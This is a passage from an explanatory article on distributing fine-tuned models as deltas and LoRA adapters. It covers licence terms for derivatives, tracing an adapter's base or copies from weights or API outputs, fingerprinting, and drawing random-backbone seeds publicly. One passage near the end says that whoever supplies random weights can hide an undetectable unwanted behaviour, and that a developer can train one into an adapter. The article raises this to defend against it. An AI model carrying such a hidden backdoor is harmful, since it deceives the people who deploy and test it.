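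Other groups also released deltas. CarperAI trained Vicuna further with human feedback and released the result as StableVicuna in April 2023. According to the European Open Source AI Index's *StableVicuna* entry, users had to add its delta to LLaMA-13B, not to Vicuna. This works because deltas can be added together. If the first round of training raises a weight by 0.03 and the second lowers it by 0.01, the combined delta for that weight is 0.02, so the user doesn't need a copy of Vicuna.

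### OpenAssistant's XOR files

OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, used a different operation, XOR, for its 30-billion-weight model. Computers store each weight as a row of bits. XOR compares two rows and gives 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. In binary, 3 is 011 and 5 is 101, so their XOR is 110, or 6. Taking the XOR of 6 and 3 gives back 5.

In *What exactly does xor_codec.py do?*, a discussion that vgoklani started on Hugging Face, another user explained the release with an example. If LLaMA's weights were 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and OpenAssistant's were 1, 2, 5, 6, 9, the published file would contain 0, 0, 6, 2, 12. A member of OpenAssistant confirmed there that the purpose was to comply with Meta's licence.

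XOR involves no rounding, so it reproduces the fine-tuned model bit for bit if the base is exactly right, but even a slightly different base can produce weights that are far off. Suppose a weight is 0.5 in the base and 0.375 in the fine-tuned model, but a user's copy of the base has 0.49976, the next lower number in the 16-bit format. Adding the ordinary delta of −0.125 gives 0.37476, which is almost right. XOR gives 0.7495, about twice the correct value, because 0.5 and 0.49976 differ in twelve of their sixteen bits despite being so close in value.

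OpenAssistant therefore had to publish detailed instructions for reconstructing its model. They list exact versions of Python and the software libraries, with a warning that other versions may produce weights that don't match the XOR files. Users compare five checksums before converting LLaMA to Hugging Face's format, fourteen after the conversion, and fourteen more after applying the XOR. The process had been tested only on Linux, and some users reported that it failed on Windows. Someone rebuilding a backbone from a seed faces much the same difficulties, even though OpenAssistant's users got every number from a file.

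### Whether the delta restrained anyone

By the time Vicuna appeared, LLaMA was no longer hard to get. Fortune (2023) reported on March 8 that someone had leaked the model to 4chan, an anonymous message board, and that anyone could download it. Meta responded with takedown notices. On March 20, a company acting for Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove llama-dl, a project for downloading the weights. GitHub applied the notice to the project and all its copies, 403 repositories in total.

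LLaMA itself remained in circulation. A Hugging Face repository called *llama 7b* offers the converted weights for download, with a request that only people Meta has approved use them. In its instructions, OpenAssistant suggests a third party's copy of LLaMA-30B to users who can't obtain the original. With such copies available, the delta was only an inconvenience to people willing to ignore the licence.

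*Runaway LLaMA*, an article about the leak, pointed out that bad actors would use the leaked model while conscientious researchers respected Meta's copyright. Its example was a Stanford group that had fine-tuned LLaMA to make a model called Alpaca and was holding back the weights while it discussed the matter with Meta. A delta let such researchers publish their work without waiting for an agreement. It reduced the publisher's legal risk but did little to prevent misuse of the finished model.

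LMSYS switched from deltas to merged weights with Vicuna v1.3, released on June 22, 2023. It gave no reason in its release notes. A new base licence can't explain the change, because v1.3 still used the original LLaMA. Vicuna didn't move to Llama 2, which Meta allowed people to redistribute, until v1.5 on August 1. LMSYS may have decided that deltas were inconvenient and no longer served a purpose, since copies of LLaMA were widely available. Merging didn't change the legal terms. The European Open Source AI Index's *Vicuna* entry quotes LMSYS's instruction to use the model under LLaMA's licence.

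### One-bit deltas

A year later, researchers returned to deltas to save space. LoRA keeps fine-tuned models small, but fewer than a fifth of the 2,307 public leaderboard models that *BitDelta* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) examined were reported to use only LoRA. Most of the rest came from full fine-tuning or from merging several models, so each needed as much storage as its base.

BitDelta compresses the delta after training. For each weight, it stores only one bit, which records whether the change was up or down. It multiplies all the signs in a matrix by a single number, initially the average size of the changes. In the four-weight example, the changes were 0.03, −0.01, −0.04 and 0.02, so the average size is 0.025. BitDelta would store them as up, down, down, up and rebuild the weights as 0.525, −0.225, 0.075 and 0.325. A short round of training then adjusts the multiplier for each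 matrix so that the compressed model's outputs more closely match those of the uncompressed fine-tuned model.

Storing the difference between a fine-tuned Llama 2-7B and its base at one bit per weight instead of sixteen turns a 13.48 GB model into a 1.24 GB delta. The reduction is less than sixteenfold because Liu and colleagues left the embedding table and output layer uncompressed. A hundred fine-tuned versions plus one shared base would take about 137 GB, compared with 1,348 GB as full copies. A server can also keep one base in GPU memory and switch between deltas as requests come in.

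Models rebuilt from a one-bit delta lose little accuracy. On GSM8K, a school maths test, Llama 2-7B scored 13.6%, Meta's chat version 22.7%, and the chat version with a one-bit delta 20.2%. A low-rank approximation, which stores the same delta as two thin matrices, scored 17.8% at best at rank 128, where it is about the same size as the one-bit delta. Full fine-tuning changes the weights in too many directions for the two matrices to capture, so a developer who wants a small LoRA file should train one from the start.

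Because BitDelta works on finished models, anyone with both the base and fine-tuned weights can make the split. The fine-tuner doesn't have to plan for it or agree to it.

### What counts as a derivative today

Someone who trains a LoRA on an open-weight model and uploads only A and B distributes none of the base model's weights. Whether the base model's licence still applies depends mostly on how the licence defines a derivative. LMSYS faced this question in 2023, and it now arises for every adapter. The right-hand column below is a reading of the licences' wording, and a court might read it differently.

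| Licence | Operative words | Adapter published alone |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Community License | leaves "derivative works" undefined | unclear, but a naming rule probably applies |
| Gemma Terms of Use | "modifications to Gemma" and "works based on Gemma" | probably a derivative |
| CreativeML Open RAIL-M | "all modifications to the Model, works based on the Model" | probably a derivative |
| FLUX.1 [dev] Non-Commercial License | includes any "customized or fine-tuned version" | probably a derivative |
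| Apache 2.0 | excludes works that "remain separable from" the original | probably not a derivative |

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) is the hardest to interpret. Anyone who distributes Llama 4 or "any derivative works thereof" has to include a copy of the agreement and display the words "Built with Llama". Meta doesn't define derivative works, so the phrase presumably means what it does in copyright law, which again raises the question of whether anyone can own weights at all.

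A second rule doesn't depend on that phrase. A developer who uses Llama 4 or its outputs to "create, train, fine tune, or otherwise improve an AI model" must begin the name of any such model they distribute with "Llama". This rule probably covers a Llama adapter, since the developer made it by training on Llama, unless an adapter by itself doesn't count as an AI model. Under these terms, LMSYS would have had to call Vicuna something like Llama-Vicuna.

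Under Meta's Llama license, developers own the derivatives they make, as far as Meta is concerned. If Meta ends the agreement because of a breach, the developer must delete the Llama materials, but the termination clause doesn't mention the developer's derivatives. The developer could apparently keep an adapter file but would have no licensed base model to run it on.

These terms were still current in the second half of 2026. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) lists an August update that changed only the web addresses in the text. Meta also acts against some derivatives. According to AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*, the open-source project Heretic removed its modified Llama models in 2026 after Meta sent it a legal notice.

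Google's terms for its earlier Gemma models are broader and clearer. "Works based on Gemma" easily covers a file whose numbers came from training on Gemma. The definition even includes a separate model trained on Gemma's outputs to perform similarly. Anyone who distributes a derivative must pass Google's use restrictions on to recipients. But Google seems to have dropped these terms for Gemma 4. Featherless' *Chimera-X-26B-A4B* (2026) lists a merger of several Gemma 4 variants under Apache 2.0, which its creator could hardly have chosen if the older terms still applied. An adapter for Gemma 3 can therefore come with quite different obligations from one for Gemma 4.

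Stable Diffusion v1.5, the image generator in the LoRA-X experiments, was first released under the CreativeML Open RAIL-M licence. Like other OpenRAIL licences, it allows free use except for a list of banned purposes, such as giving medical advice. Its definition of a derivative is similar to Gemma's, and anyone who shares a derivative must keep the bans in force. An artist who uploads a 34 MB style adapter for the model must therefore include the bans, even though the file contains none of the original weights.

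The licence for FLUX.1 [dev], an image generator from Black Forest Labs, has a greater practical effect because it allows only non-commercial use. If an adapter shared separately is a "customized or fine-tuned version" of the model, or a work based on it, its creator can't sell it without another licence from the company.

Apache 2.0 dates from 2004 and was written for ordinary software. Its definition of derivative works excludes those that "merely link (or bind by name) to the interfaces of" the original, such as a program that calls a library. A LoRA file is quite similar, since it is a separate file whose labels name the matrices where its numbers belong. But training fitted those numbers to the base, so they are arguably less independent than an ordinary program. The classification matters little, because Apache 2.0 lets people release derivatives under their own terms if they keep the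 notices and include the licence.

Some developers license adapters and base models separately. In disinfozone's *kenosistron lora*, a 2026 release for a large NVIDIA model, the adapter has the permissive MIT licence, while NVIDIA's licence covers the base model and the merged versions. Recipients can choose between the small adapter and a 230 GB merged model.

### A release with two parents

Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) took the more cautious course of applying the base's licence to the adapter as well. Their paper, *NinaXander*, joins two unrelated language models, RWKV-4-Raven-7B and Tulu-Pythia-6.9b. Text passes through the first layers of one model, a trained converter translates the resulting numbers into the other model's coordinates, and the second model's remaining layers produce the output. The converter, which they call an adapter, connects two frozen models, whereas a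 LoRA corrects one. It has 268.5 million parameters, 1.9% of the two models' combined 14.25 billion.

The release has three repositories. One contains only the adapter. The other two each add full copies of both parent models, about 28.5 GB at two bytes per weight. All three use the AI2 AI Model License for non-commercial research, because it applies to the Pythia parent and is the stricter of the two parents' licences. A notice file credits both parents. Users can therefore tell which licence applies without having to decide whether the adapter is a derivative.

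The release also includes SHA-256 hashes of the parent models used in training, so users can check that they have the same weights. But Kotama and colleagues didn't record the file name or version of the original RWKV weights before converting them to another format. The hash identifies their converted copy but not the download it came from, so they couldn't establish what length of text that parent was trained on. Developers can avoid this problem by recording the base model's exact version as well as its hash, as *MSM mix aft adapters* does.

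### Apple's adapters and hosted fine-tuning

Companies also split models to keep control of the base. Apple's on-device language model comes with the operating system, and app developers can train adapters for it using a toolkit that Apple released in 2025. Each adapter takes up about 160 MB and works with only one version of the model, so an app that supports several versions needs a separate adapter for each.

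Developers can train and test an adapter without special permission, but to include it in a published app they need an entitlement, a permission that Apple grants to a developer's account. Apple therefore controls both the base and the right to deploy adapters for it, even though the developer supplies the data and does the training. The base on a customer's phone changes when the customer updates the system, so developers can't keep using the old version as they could with an ordinary open-weight base.

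Hosted fine-tuning services train models on their own computers, using examples the customer uploads. They differ in what they give the customer afterward. When OpenAI introduced fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, it kept the weights and gave customers a model name to use in API requests. Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines Lab, lets customers export their adapters. In *hereditary weights*, Conmy published a collection that includes LoRA adapter files from Tinker, without the base models, for others to load onto their own copies of those models.

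Being able to download an adapter matters most when a service changes. ConductAtlas (2026) recorded in July that Meta had removed the section on fine-tuning from the terms of its hosted Llama API. A customer who has downloaded an adapter for an open-weight base can move it to another provider that runs the same checkpoint. If the adapter stays with the service, the customer can only train a replacement from the original data or distil one from saved outputs, if there are any.

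### What a seed changes

In all these cases, the adapter or delta depends on a trained base, and the owner of that base can set conditions. A LottaLoRA release with no pretrained parts has no such owner, so no base licence can impose a naming rule, a list of banned uses or a limit to non-commercial work on the adapter. The developer can choose the terms for everything they trained. (Whether anyone can own a seed, or the weights it generates, is a separate legal question.)

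A model with a random backbone can still carry licence obligations from its other parts or its training data. Hazan and colleagues' flower classifier kept pretrained parts of a Vision Transformer, and their film-review network used DistilBERT's tokenizer, so the licences of those parts still matter. If a developer trains a LottaLoRA adapter on text generated by Llama 4, Meta's naming rule for models trained on Llama's outputs would require the resulting model's name to start with "Llama", even if the backbone is entirely random.

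The same rule could still apply when a developer moves an adapter from one base model to another. Trans-LoRA trains the new adapter on answers generated by the old base. A developer moving an adapter from Llama 4 to Gemma 4 would therefore need to check Meta's terms as well as Google's, even though the new adapter works only with Gemma.

Most of the other seed-based methods don't avoid the base model's licence either. VeRA, TinyLoRA and MeZO logs still need a pretrained model, and under a definition as broad as "works based on" the model, even TinyLoRA's 26 bytes might count as a derivative. SeedLM needs no separate base model, but its seeds are chosen to approximate an existing model's trained weights. A SeedLM version of Llama 3 70B is a compressed copy of Meta's model, so its publisher has no obvious way around Meta's licence.

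## Tracing where an adapter came from

Licence terms that come with a base model are easy to ignore if nobody can tell which base an adapter belongs to. Suppose the clinic's appointment adapter turns up on a sharing site under another name, with an empty README. An investigator would want to know which base model the file fits, whether it is the clinic's own adapter or a similar one, and who trained it. The weights can often identify the base model, but they are much weaker evidence of copying and reveal almost nothing about who trained the adapter.

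### What uploaders declare

On Hugging Face, an uploader can name the base model in the adapter's settings file and in a base_model field at the top of the README. The site uses the README field to link the adapter to the base model's page. PEFT fills in the settings entry automatically, but if the developer loaded the base model from a local folder, the entry may contain only the path to that folder.

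Many uploaders leave such fields empty. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) measures how much this distorts the record by estimating the missing entries with a tool called SemFin and comparing the family trees of models before and after. The incomplete metadata contained 76 distinct lineage patterns, or sequences of steps by which people had turned one model into the next. Filling the gaps revealed 86 more and eliminated seven of the originals, which had been fragments of longer chains with a step missing. Overall, though, the completed record looked simpler, with a larger share of models only one step from their parent.

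The additional patterns are estimates, and filling in blank entries doesn't correct wrong ones. Even so, the study shows that declared metadata is a poor basis for measuring how people reuse models. It is also a poor basis for applying licences. If an adapter for Gemma 3 names no base, the next user has no way of knowing that Google's use restrictions may apply, and may merge the adapter into a new model and publish it without those restrictions.

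### Comparing adapters by direction

Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026), in *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, identify the base from the adapter's own numbers. They first compute the correction (α/r)BA for every adapted matrix, since different pairs of B and A can give the same product. They then write all the entries of these products as one long list, τ, and compare two adapters by the cosine of the angle between their lists:

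cos(τ₁, τ₂) = (τ₁ · τ₂) / (‖τ₁‖ ‖τ₂‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom divides by the lists' lengths as vectors, so making an adapter stronger or weaker doesn't affect the score. A cosine of 1 means both adapters change the weights in the same proportions, while 0 means the changes are orthogonal, or at right angles.

The toy adapter with B = (1, 2, 0) and A = (3, 0, 1) gives the list (3, 0, 1, 6, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0). If a second adapter has the same B but A = (3, 0, 0), its list is (3, 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives 9 + 36 = 45. The lists have lengths √50 and √45, so the cosine is 45 / (√50 × √45) ≈ 0.95.

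Adapters for different bases have cosines close to zero because each base has its own internal coordinates. The attention mechanism in each layer is divided into heads. In the models Kawamoto and colleagues used, each head compares two lists of 64 numbers, a query and a key, by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. Reordering both lists in the same way, or reversing the signs of the same entries in both, would leave the sum and the model's behaviour unchanged. Nothing in the training data favours one arrangement over another, so two separate training runs will almost certainly produce different ones. An adapter follows the arrangement of its base. Kawamoto and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, rearranging a base before training an adapter gives the same result as training first and rearranging afterwards.

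Suppose two bases need the same change, which is (1, 1, 1, 1) in the first base's coordinates, and the second base's coordinates have random signs. Of the sixteen possible sign patterns, two give a cosine of 1 or −1 between the two versions of the change, eight give 0.5 or −0.5, and six give 0. The cosines average zero, and their squares average 1/4. For a list of d entries, the average square is 1/d, so longer lists tend to have cosines closer to zero.

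A real adapter contains many such lists. The CLIP models in the experiment have 12 layers with 12 heads each, and the adapters change two matrices per head, which makes 288 blocks of 64 rows. If all the blocks are equally large, the typical cosine between adapters for different bases is at most 1/√(288 × 64), or about 0.0074.

This argument assumes that the two base models developed their coordinates independently. Kawamoto and colleagues point out that this may not hold for models descended from the same checkpoint, since further training starts from that checkpoint's coordinates.

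Two adapters for the same base move partly in the same direction because, at the start of training, the same changes reduce the error in both runs. The proof of this covers only a simplified form of training and doesn't guarantee that the overlap is large enough to be useful.

### Seven bases and 168 adapters

To test the method, Kawamoto and colleagues used seven versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. All seven have the same architecture but were trained on different collections of images. The researchers trained adapters for eight tasks, such as recognising traffic signs, car models and handwritten digits, with three seeds for each combination of base model and task. This gave 7 × 8 × 3 = 168 adapters, all of rank 16.

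| Adapters compared | Average cosine, ignoring sign |
|---|---|
| Same base, same task, different seeds | 0.424 |
| Same base, different tasks | 0.0145 |
| Different bases, same task | 0.0007 |
| Random updates of the same size | 0.0003 |

The method identified an adapter's base by computing the adapter's average cosine with reference adapters for each of the seven bases and picking the base with the highest average. The references came from the two seeds that the adapter had not used. When the references were for the same task, the method identified the base of all 168 adapters correctly. This was an easy test, because comparing only the sizes of the updates in each matrix also got all 168 right.

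They then removed every reference adapter for the task being tested, so an adapter for traffic signs, for example, had to be matched against adapters for the other seven tasks. The cosine method still got all 168 right, while comparing sizes got 26% right, against 14% for random guessing. The cosines between tasks are small, but about twenty times as large as those between bases.

The method could also detect when an adapter's true base was missing from the candidates. When Kawamoto and colleagues removed one base from the list, adapters for that base always had a lower best score than adapters for the bases still listed.

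These results are perfect, but Kawamoto and colleagues left out the cases likely to be hardest, near-duplicate checkpoints and other kinds of model. An investigator may well need to tell Qwen3-4B from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The two share much of their history, so their adapters could easily resemble each other. The investigator also needs reference adapters for every candidate base, and someone has to train them. If a vendor has withdrawn a base and nobody kept a copy or any adapters for it, the method can at most show that none of the remaining candidates fits.

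One adapter file can also work with several bases, which a single base_model entry can't properly describe. The same research group added together the seven adapters for each task and attached the sum to each base in turn. Average accuracy was 90.06%, compared with 90.34% for each base's own adapter and 59.85% for no adapter. When they left a base's own adapter out of the sum, its accuracy fell to 59.91%, so almost all of the improvement came from that adapter.

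### Adapters from different seeds

The figure for the same base and task can be much lower than 0.424. In *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on Qwen3-Omni, a model that processes text, images and sound, to predict the brain activity of people watching films. They compared 15 adapters that differed only in their seeds and found an average cosine of 0.026. The adapters still changed the predictions in almost the same way, with a correlation of 0.934 between their changes.

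Ying and colleagues attribute the low cosine similarity to the random starting values of A. B starts at zero, and if A changes little during training, every row of BA remains a mixture of A's original rows. A different seed gives A different starting rows, and two random sets of sixteen long rows are nearly orthogonal to each other.

The toy adapter shows how this can happen without any difference in behaviour. With A = (3, 0, 1), every row of the correction is a multiple of (3, 0, 1). If another seed gives A = (0, 2, 0), every row is a multiple of (0, 2, 0), and the cosine between the two adapters is zero whatever values B takes. Suppose the base represents medical text as the signal (1, 1, 0). The first adapter, with B = (1, 2, 0), turns it into 3 × (1, 2, 0) = (3, 6, 0). The second, with B = (1.5, 3, 0), turns it into 2 × (1.5, 3, 0), which is also (3, 6, 0).

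A second study, *The Effect of Tissue Detection on False Positives of Diffusion-Based Artifact Detection* (Moutselos and Maglogiannis, 2026), describes adapters trained from different seeds as "nearly orthogonal", but the distances it reports are too small for that. The adapters were trained to find flaws such as folds and ink marks in images of tissue samples. Relative to the size of the updates, the distance between them was 1.08 to 1.10. Two orthogonal updates of equal size would be √2, or about 1.41, apart. A distance of 1.09 implies a cosine of 1 − 1.09²/2, or about 0.41, which is close to the CLIP result.

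One of the three experiments found nearly orthogonal adapters and two found a substantial overlap. The experiments used different models, tasks and training settings, and none of the papers explains why their results differ. An investigator therefore can't take the CLIP figures as a standard for other models. Two adapters for the same base might have a cosine of 0.026. That might be enough to identify the base, since an average of 0.0145 was enough for CLIP, but Ying and colleagues didn't test this.

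The tissue study also shows that a shared seed can make adapters look related. Moutselos and Maglogiannis trained some adapters with the same seed on different selections of images. The distances between these adapters were only 0.21 to 0.39 (cosines of roughly 0.92 to 0.98). The selections had many images in common, which explains part of the similarity. But adapters trained on identical images with different seeds were much further apart, so the seed influenced the weights more than the change of data. Many developers leave the seed at a popular value such as 42, so two who fine-tune the same base on similar data could produce adapters that look like copies of each other.

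### Detecting a copied adapter

An exact copy of an adapter has the same hash as the original, so it is easy to identify. A copier can change the hash by doubling the adapter's B matrix and halving its A matrix, or by slightly scaling up the whole weight update, BA, but the cosine similarity between the copy's update and the original's is still 1. An adapter that someone has mixed with others is harder to detect.

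Kawamoto and colleagues tried this with mixtures of two, four or seven adapters for different bases. They compressed each mixture to rank 16 and compared it with a register of known adapters. If the other adapters in a mixture are nearly orthogonal to a registered adapter, they add almost nothing to its score, so a high score suggests that the registered adapter is in the mixture.

The method made no errors in separating mixtures that contained the registered adapter from mixtures that left it out. It did much worse when the researchers replaced the registered adapter with one they had trained separately for the same base model and task. In that test, with a threshold meant to allow a 5% false alarm rate, it detected only 52% of the mixtures that contained the registered adapter.

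This second test is closer to a real dispute, because the accused developer will usually say they trained their own adapter for the same purpose. A high score shows that a file contains something made for that base and task, but not that the developer copied a particular file. Real mixtures could be even harder to trace, since people normally combine adapters for one base, and those overlap more than adapters for seven different bases.

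Comparing weights also fails when someone moves an adapter to another base by distillation. Methods such as Trans-LoRA and Heirloom train a new adapter on the old model's answers. The new weights should therefore carry the signature of the new base, even though the behaviour came from the old adapter.

### Reading what an adapter does

When an adapter has no documentation, an investigator may also want to know what its developer trained it to do. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, try to infer this from the weights alone, without running the base model. They apply a singular value decomposition to each product BA, which gives the same directions and strengths however BA is split into B and A. They then train a small transformer on the directions and strengths from a large collection of adapters whose purpose or quality they already know, and test it on adapters it hasn't seen.

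It detected features of faces best, with an AUROC score of 0.90, compared with 0.74 for features of birds and 0.61 for emotions. Guessing would score 0.5. The researchers trained the face and bird adapters, which were for Stable Diffusion v1.4, on photographs with particular features. They trained the emotion adapters, which were for Llama-3.2-3B, on texts expressing particular emotions.

W2T was much better at predicting quality. For adapters trained on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, its predictions of the test score were off by an average of 0.32 points. Han and colleagues also used the same trained model to search a mixed collection for adapters with the same purpose. On a ranking scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.99 for harder science questions and 0.88 for programming, but only 0.25 for school maths, where a plain cosine comparison of the raw weights scored 0.33.

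W2T could help a hosting site sort thousands of adapters with empty READMEs if it has enough labelled examples for the same base model. It is less suited to finding a purpose that nobody has labelled. It would also give Hazan and colleagues' three-seed adapter one description for all three of its tasks.

Kawamoto and colleagues also retrained W2T to name an adapter's base. It identified every known base correctly but was less reliable at detecting when the true base was missing from its training. Its AUROC for this averaged 0.970, but in one of 63 tests it fell to 0.375, worse than guessing. The plain cosine made no mistakes in the same test and needed no training.

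### Tracing an adapter behind an API

A company that offers a fine-tuned model through an API doesn't give out its weights, so an investigator can only send requests and study the answers. A fine-tuned model still tends to answer much like its parent. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) uses this similarity to test statistically whether one language model derives from another. The test is suited to identifying which base model a company used, and it applies to merged models as well as separate adapters.

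Yao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do PEFT Adaptations Leak Structure?*, look for information about the adapter itself, assuming that the investigator already knows the base and can run it. The investigator sends the same text to the service and the base, then subtracts the base's score for each possible answer from the service's score, which leaves the adapter's effect.

A classifier tries to use these differences to identify the type of adapter, such as a LoRA or a set of inserted layers. Among services that judge whether one sentence follows from another, it was right for 8 of 12 that used BERT and 21 of 24 that used RoBERTa. It could also place some adapters in a broad range of ranks. It got 8 of 9 right in two settings, but 4 of 9 in a third, which was no better than chance.

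The result most relevant to copying comes from Yao and colleagues, who tested a method for detecting whether two services run the same adapter. The non-matching pairs were adapters they had trained separately with the same base, task, type and rank. On five held-out services, the method had an AUROC of 0.940. At a threshold that caught 95% of true matches, it also wrongly accepted 10% of non-matching pairs. An investigator who used that threshold to compare the clinic's adapter with 200 similar but independent services would expect about 20 false matches, so a match justifies further investigation but doesn't prove copying.

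The method needs a service that returns scores for the possible answers. Its accuracy was close to chance when the service returned only its chosen label or when the model wrote free text, which is all an ordinary chatbot returns. The investigator also has to know the base model. Small differences between the investigator's copy and the service's version had little effect on identifying the type of adapter, but the method couldn't reliably detect that the copy was wrong.

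### Marks that a developer adds

A developer can prepare for a dispute by adding a fingerprint to the model before releasing it, typically by training it to give an unusual answer to a few secret prompts. If a suspect model later gives the same answers, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Kawamoto and colleagues describe two versions for adapters. LoRA-FP adds the fingerprint during fine-tuning. LoRA-Key puts a watermark for image generators in a separate adapter, which its owner can combine with other adapters.

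The mark can also be in the training data. *Statistical Signal Amplification for Watermark Verification in Low-Rank Diffusion Adaptations* describes hiding invisible watermarks in pictures, training a LoRA on them and then looking for traces of the watermarks in the images it generates. An artist could use this as evidence that someone had trained an adapter on their work, but not to identify who.

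A fingerprint can support a claim of ownership, but a thief can add one too. If both parties can produce secret prompts that work, they need to establish whose fingerprint came first. The original developer can do this by publishing a hash of the prompts and answers before releasing the model. The hash keeps them secret, and its publication date shows that the developer had them by then.

None of these methods can identify the person who trained an unmarked adapter. A digital signature comes closest. The developer signs the adapter's hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. But a signature proves only that the key's holder approved the file, which someone else may have trained. To support a claim to have trained an adapter, a developer can keep the data, code, seeds and some intermediate checkpoints so that an auditor can repeat part of the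 run.

### What a published seed proves

A LottaLoRA release gives unusually good evidence about its base. Anyone with the seed and the specification can regenerate the random backbone and compare its hash with the published one, instead of relying on the uploader's word. With some of the task's data, they can also test whether the adapter matches the backbone by measuring accuracy, which can drop sharply with the wrong backbone, as it did on MNIST.

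The cosine method might also work well for random backbones. For pretrained models, Kawamoto and colleagues have to assume that the coordinates of different bases are independent. Backbones generated from different seeds should have independent coordinates from the start, if the random values are as likely to be positive as negative. This remains a prediction, because their experiments covered only pretrained bases.

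Regenerating the backbone reveals nothing about the rest of the release. A developer could train the adapter on stolen medical records, or copy it from someone else, and the backbone would still match its hash.

If many developers adopted one published seed as a universal base, as Hazan and colleagues suggest, every adapter would fit that base, so it would no longer help to tell the developers apart. Their adapters might also look more alike than they should if the shared seed generated the starting values of A as well as the backbone. Everyone would then begin training from the same random directions, and the tissue study suggests that this alone can leave a strong resemblance. Developers can avoid this second problem by sharing a seed for the backbone and using their own seeds for A.

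### Choosing a seed in public

A shared backbone also gives power to whoever chooses the seed. Theoretical work in cryptography shows that, in some simple networks with random weights, whoever supplies the random numbers can hide an unwanted behaviour in them. Under standard assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard, nobody else can detect it, even with full access to the network.

Those results apply to idealised networks whose weights an attacker can choose freely. With a standard generator, the developer has less freedom and can only try one seed after another. But a developer who tries a million seeds can expect to find about one backbone with a one-in-a-million property. They might do this simply to get a better test score. In the Parameter Golf contest, fielding's three seeds gave slightly different scores, and reporting only the best would have made the method look better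 than it was.

A familiar seed such as 42 is only partly reassuring, because the developer also chooses the specification. Hazan and colleagues tried 22 distributions. Combined with three software frameworks and two orders for filling each matrix, these give 132 different backbones from seed 42.

A public procedure can remove most of this freedom:

1. The developer publishes the complete specification, except for the seed.
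2. The developer announces which public source of random numbers they will use, and at what future time. The source could be a randomness beacon, a service that publishes a new random number at regular intervals.
3. When the time comes, the developer combines the beacon's number with the name of the release and hashes the two together. The result is the seed.
4. The developer generates the backbone and publishes its hash.

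Anyone can repeat the last two steps. The developer can't steer the result without controlling the beacon, because they fixed everything else before the number existed. They could still abandon a seed they didn't like and announce a new draw, but the first announcement would remain on record and they would have to explain it.

Developers who don't trust any single source can generate the seed together. Suppose three groups each choose a number from 0 to 15, add them up and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. If they choose 7, 4 and 11, the total is 22 and the seed is 6. Every seed is equally likely as long as one group chooses at random and nobody can change their number after seeing the others. To prevent such changes, each group first publishes a hash of its number, and they reveal the numbers only when all the hashes are public. In practice the numbers have to be far longer, or someone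 could work out a number from its hash by trying all sixteen possibilities. The groups also need to agree in advance what happens if one of them refuses to reveal its number, since the last group to reveal can calculate the seed before anyone else.

Drawing the seed publicly protects only the backbone. The developer still chooses the training data and can train an unwanted behaviour into the adapter, so recipients need to test the finished model no matter how its seed was chosen.

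## Controlling access when a model comes in parts

Withholding one part of a model keeps others from running the model only if they can't get that part elsewhere, make a substitute or do without it. Whether they can depends on the part and on which other parts are public.

| Arrangement | Who can run the adapted model | Who can copy it | After one leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public base, private adapter | people who have the adapter | the same people | the adapter works on every copy of the base |
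| Gated base, public adapter | people whom the base's owner approves | the same people, though anyone can copy the adapter | every public adapter for that base becomes usable |
| Secret seed, public adapter | people who have the seed, can guess it or can do without it | the same people, though anyone can copy the adapter | the developer has to retrain the adapter for a new seed |
| Everything hosted | customers whom the host accepts | the host's staff | depends on which part leaked |

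### A private adapter on a public base

If the clinic runs its appointment adapter on Qwen3-1.7B, many people already have the base, so the 35 MB adapter is the only part the clinic can protect. Keeping it private stops others from testing the file for traces of patients' records and from using what the model learned from the clinic's data. A competitor with similar data can still train an adapter for the same job.

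A single leak ends this protection. The clinic can train a better adapter, but the leaked one will keep working because the downloaded checkpoint never changes. A leaked adapter for Apple's on-device model would be less useful, since a system update can replace the base model it needs and nobody can ship the adapter in an app without Apple's entitlement.

### A gated base with public adapters

Hugging Face calls a model "gated" if its publisher has turned on access requests. If only the base model is gated, anyone can download the adapter, but the owner of the base decides who can run it. Publishers can gate an adapter's page in the same way.

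When a publisher gates a model on Hugging Face, the site by default approves every access request automatically once the user has shared some personal information, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*. This gives the publisher a list of users but doesn't check whether they are suitable. Publishers who want to decide who gets access have to switch to manual approval.

Meta reviews requests for Llama manually. In the forum thread *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, a user had obtained access on Meta's own site but not on Hugging Face. Someone explained that Meta's employees make these decisions and that Hugging Face doesn't normally intervene. Manual review can exclude people with ordinary purposes. In August 2026, landrock0720 posted *Request for Manual Review / Reset of Rejected SAM 3 Access*, asking Meta to reconsider refusing them access to SAM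 3.1, a model that outlines objects in images. The user described a plan to label pictures of industrial materials.

Hugging Face says publishers can withdraw a user's access at any time, whether the approval was manual or automatic. This blocks further downloads but doesn't delete the copy on the user's disk. If that copy turns up on another site, the publisher can't tell from the files who leaked it, because every approved user normally receives the same ones.

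If a base model leaks, anyone with a copy can combine it with any public adapter made for it. In 2023, leaked copies of LLaMA let people without Meta's approval use the public deltas. The owner can also accidentally expose a base model by releasing several merged fine-tunes, because others can use them together to recover the weights they share.

### A secret seed

The developer of a LottaLoRA model could publish the adapter and sell the seed. Anyone could download the 109 MB adapter for the largest language model, but only customers would have the number needed to rebuild its backbone. Hazan and colleagues treat the seed as one of the parts to distribute, but it looks rather like a key, because one of their adapters performed a different task with each of three seeds.

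A key has to be hard to guess because an attacker can test guesses. The attacker can use a guessed key to rebuild part of the backbone and compare its hash with the one in the reconstruction specification, so publishing a hash for honest recipients also helps attackers. Without a hash, the attacker can still run the model on a few examples and see whether the answers make sense.

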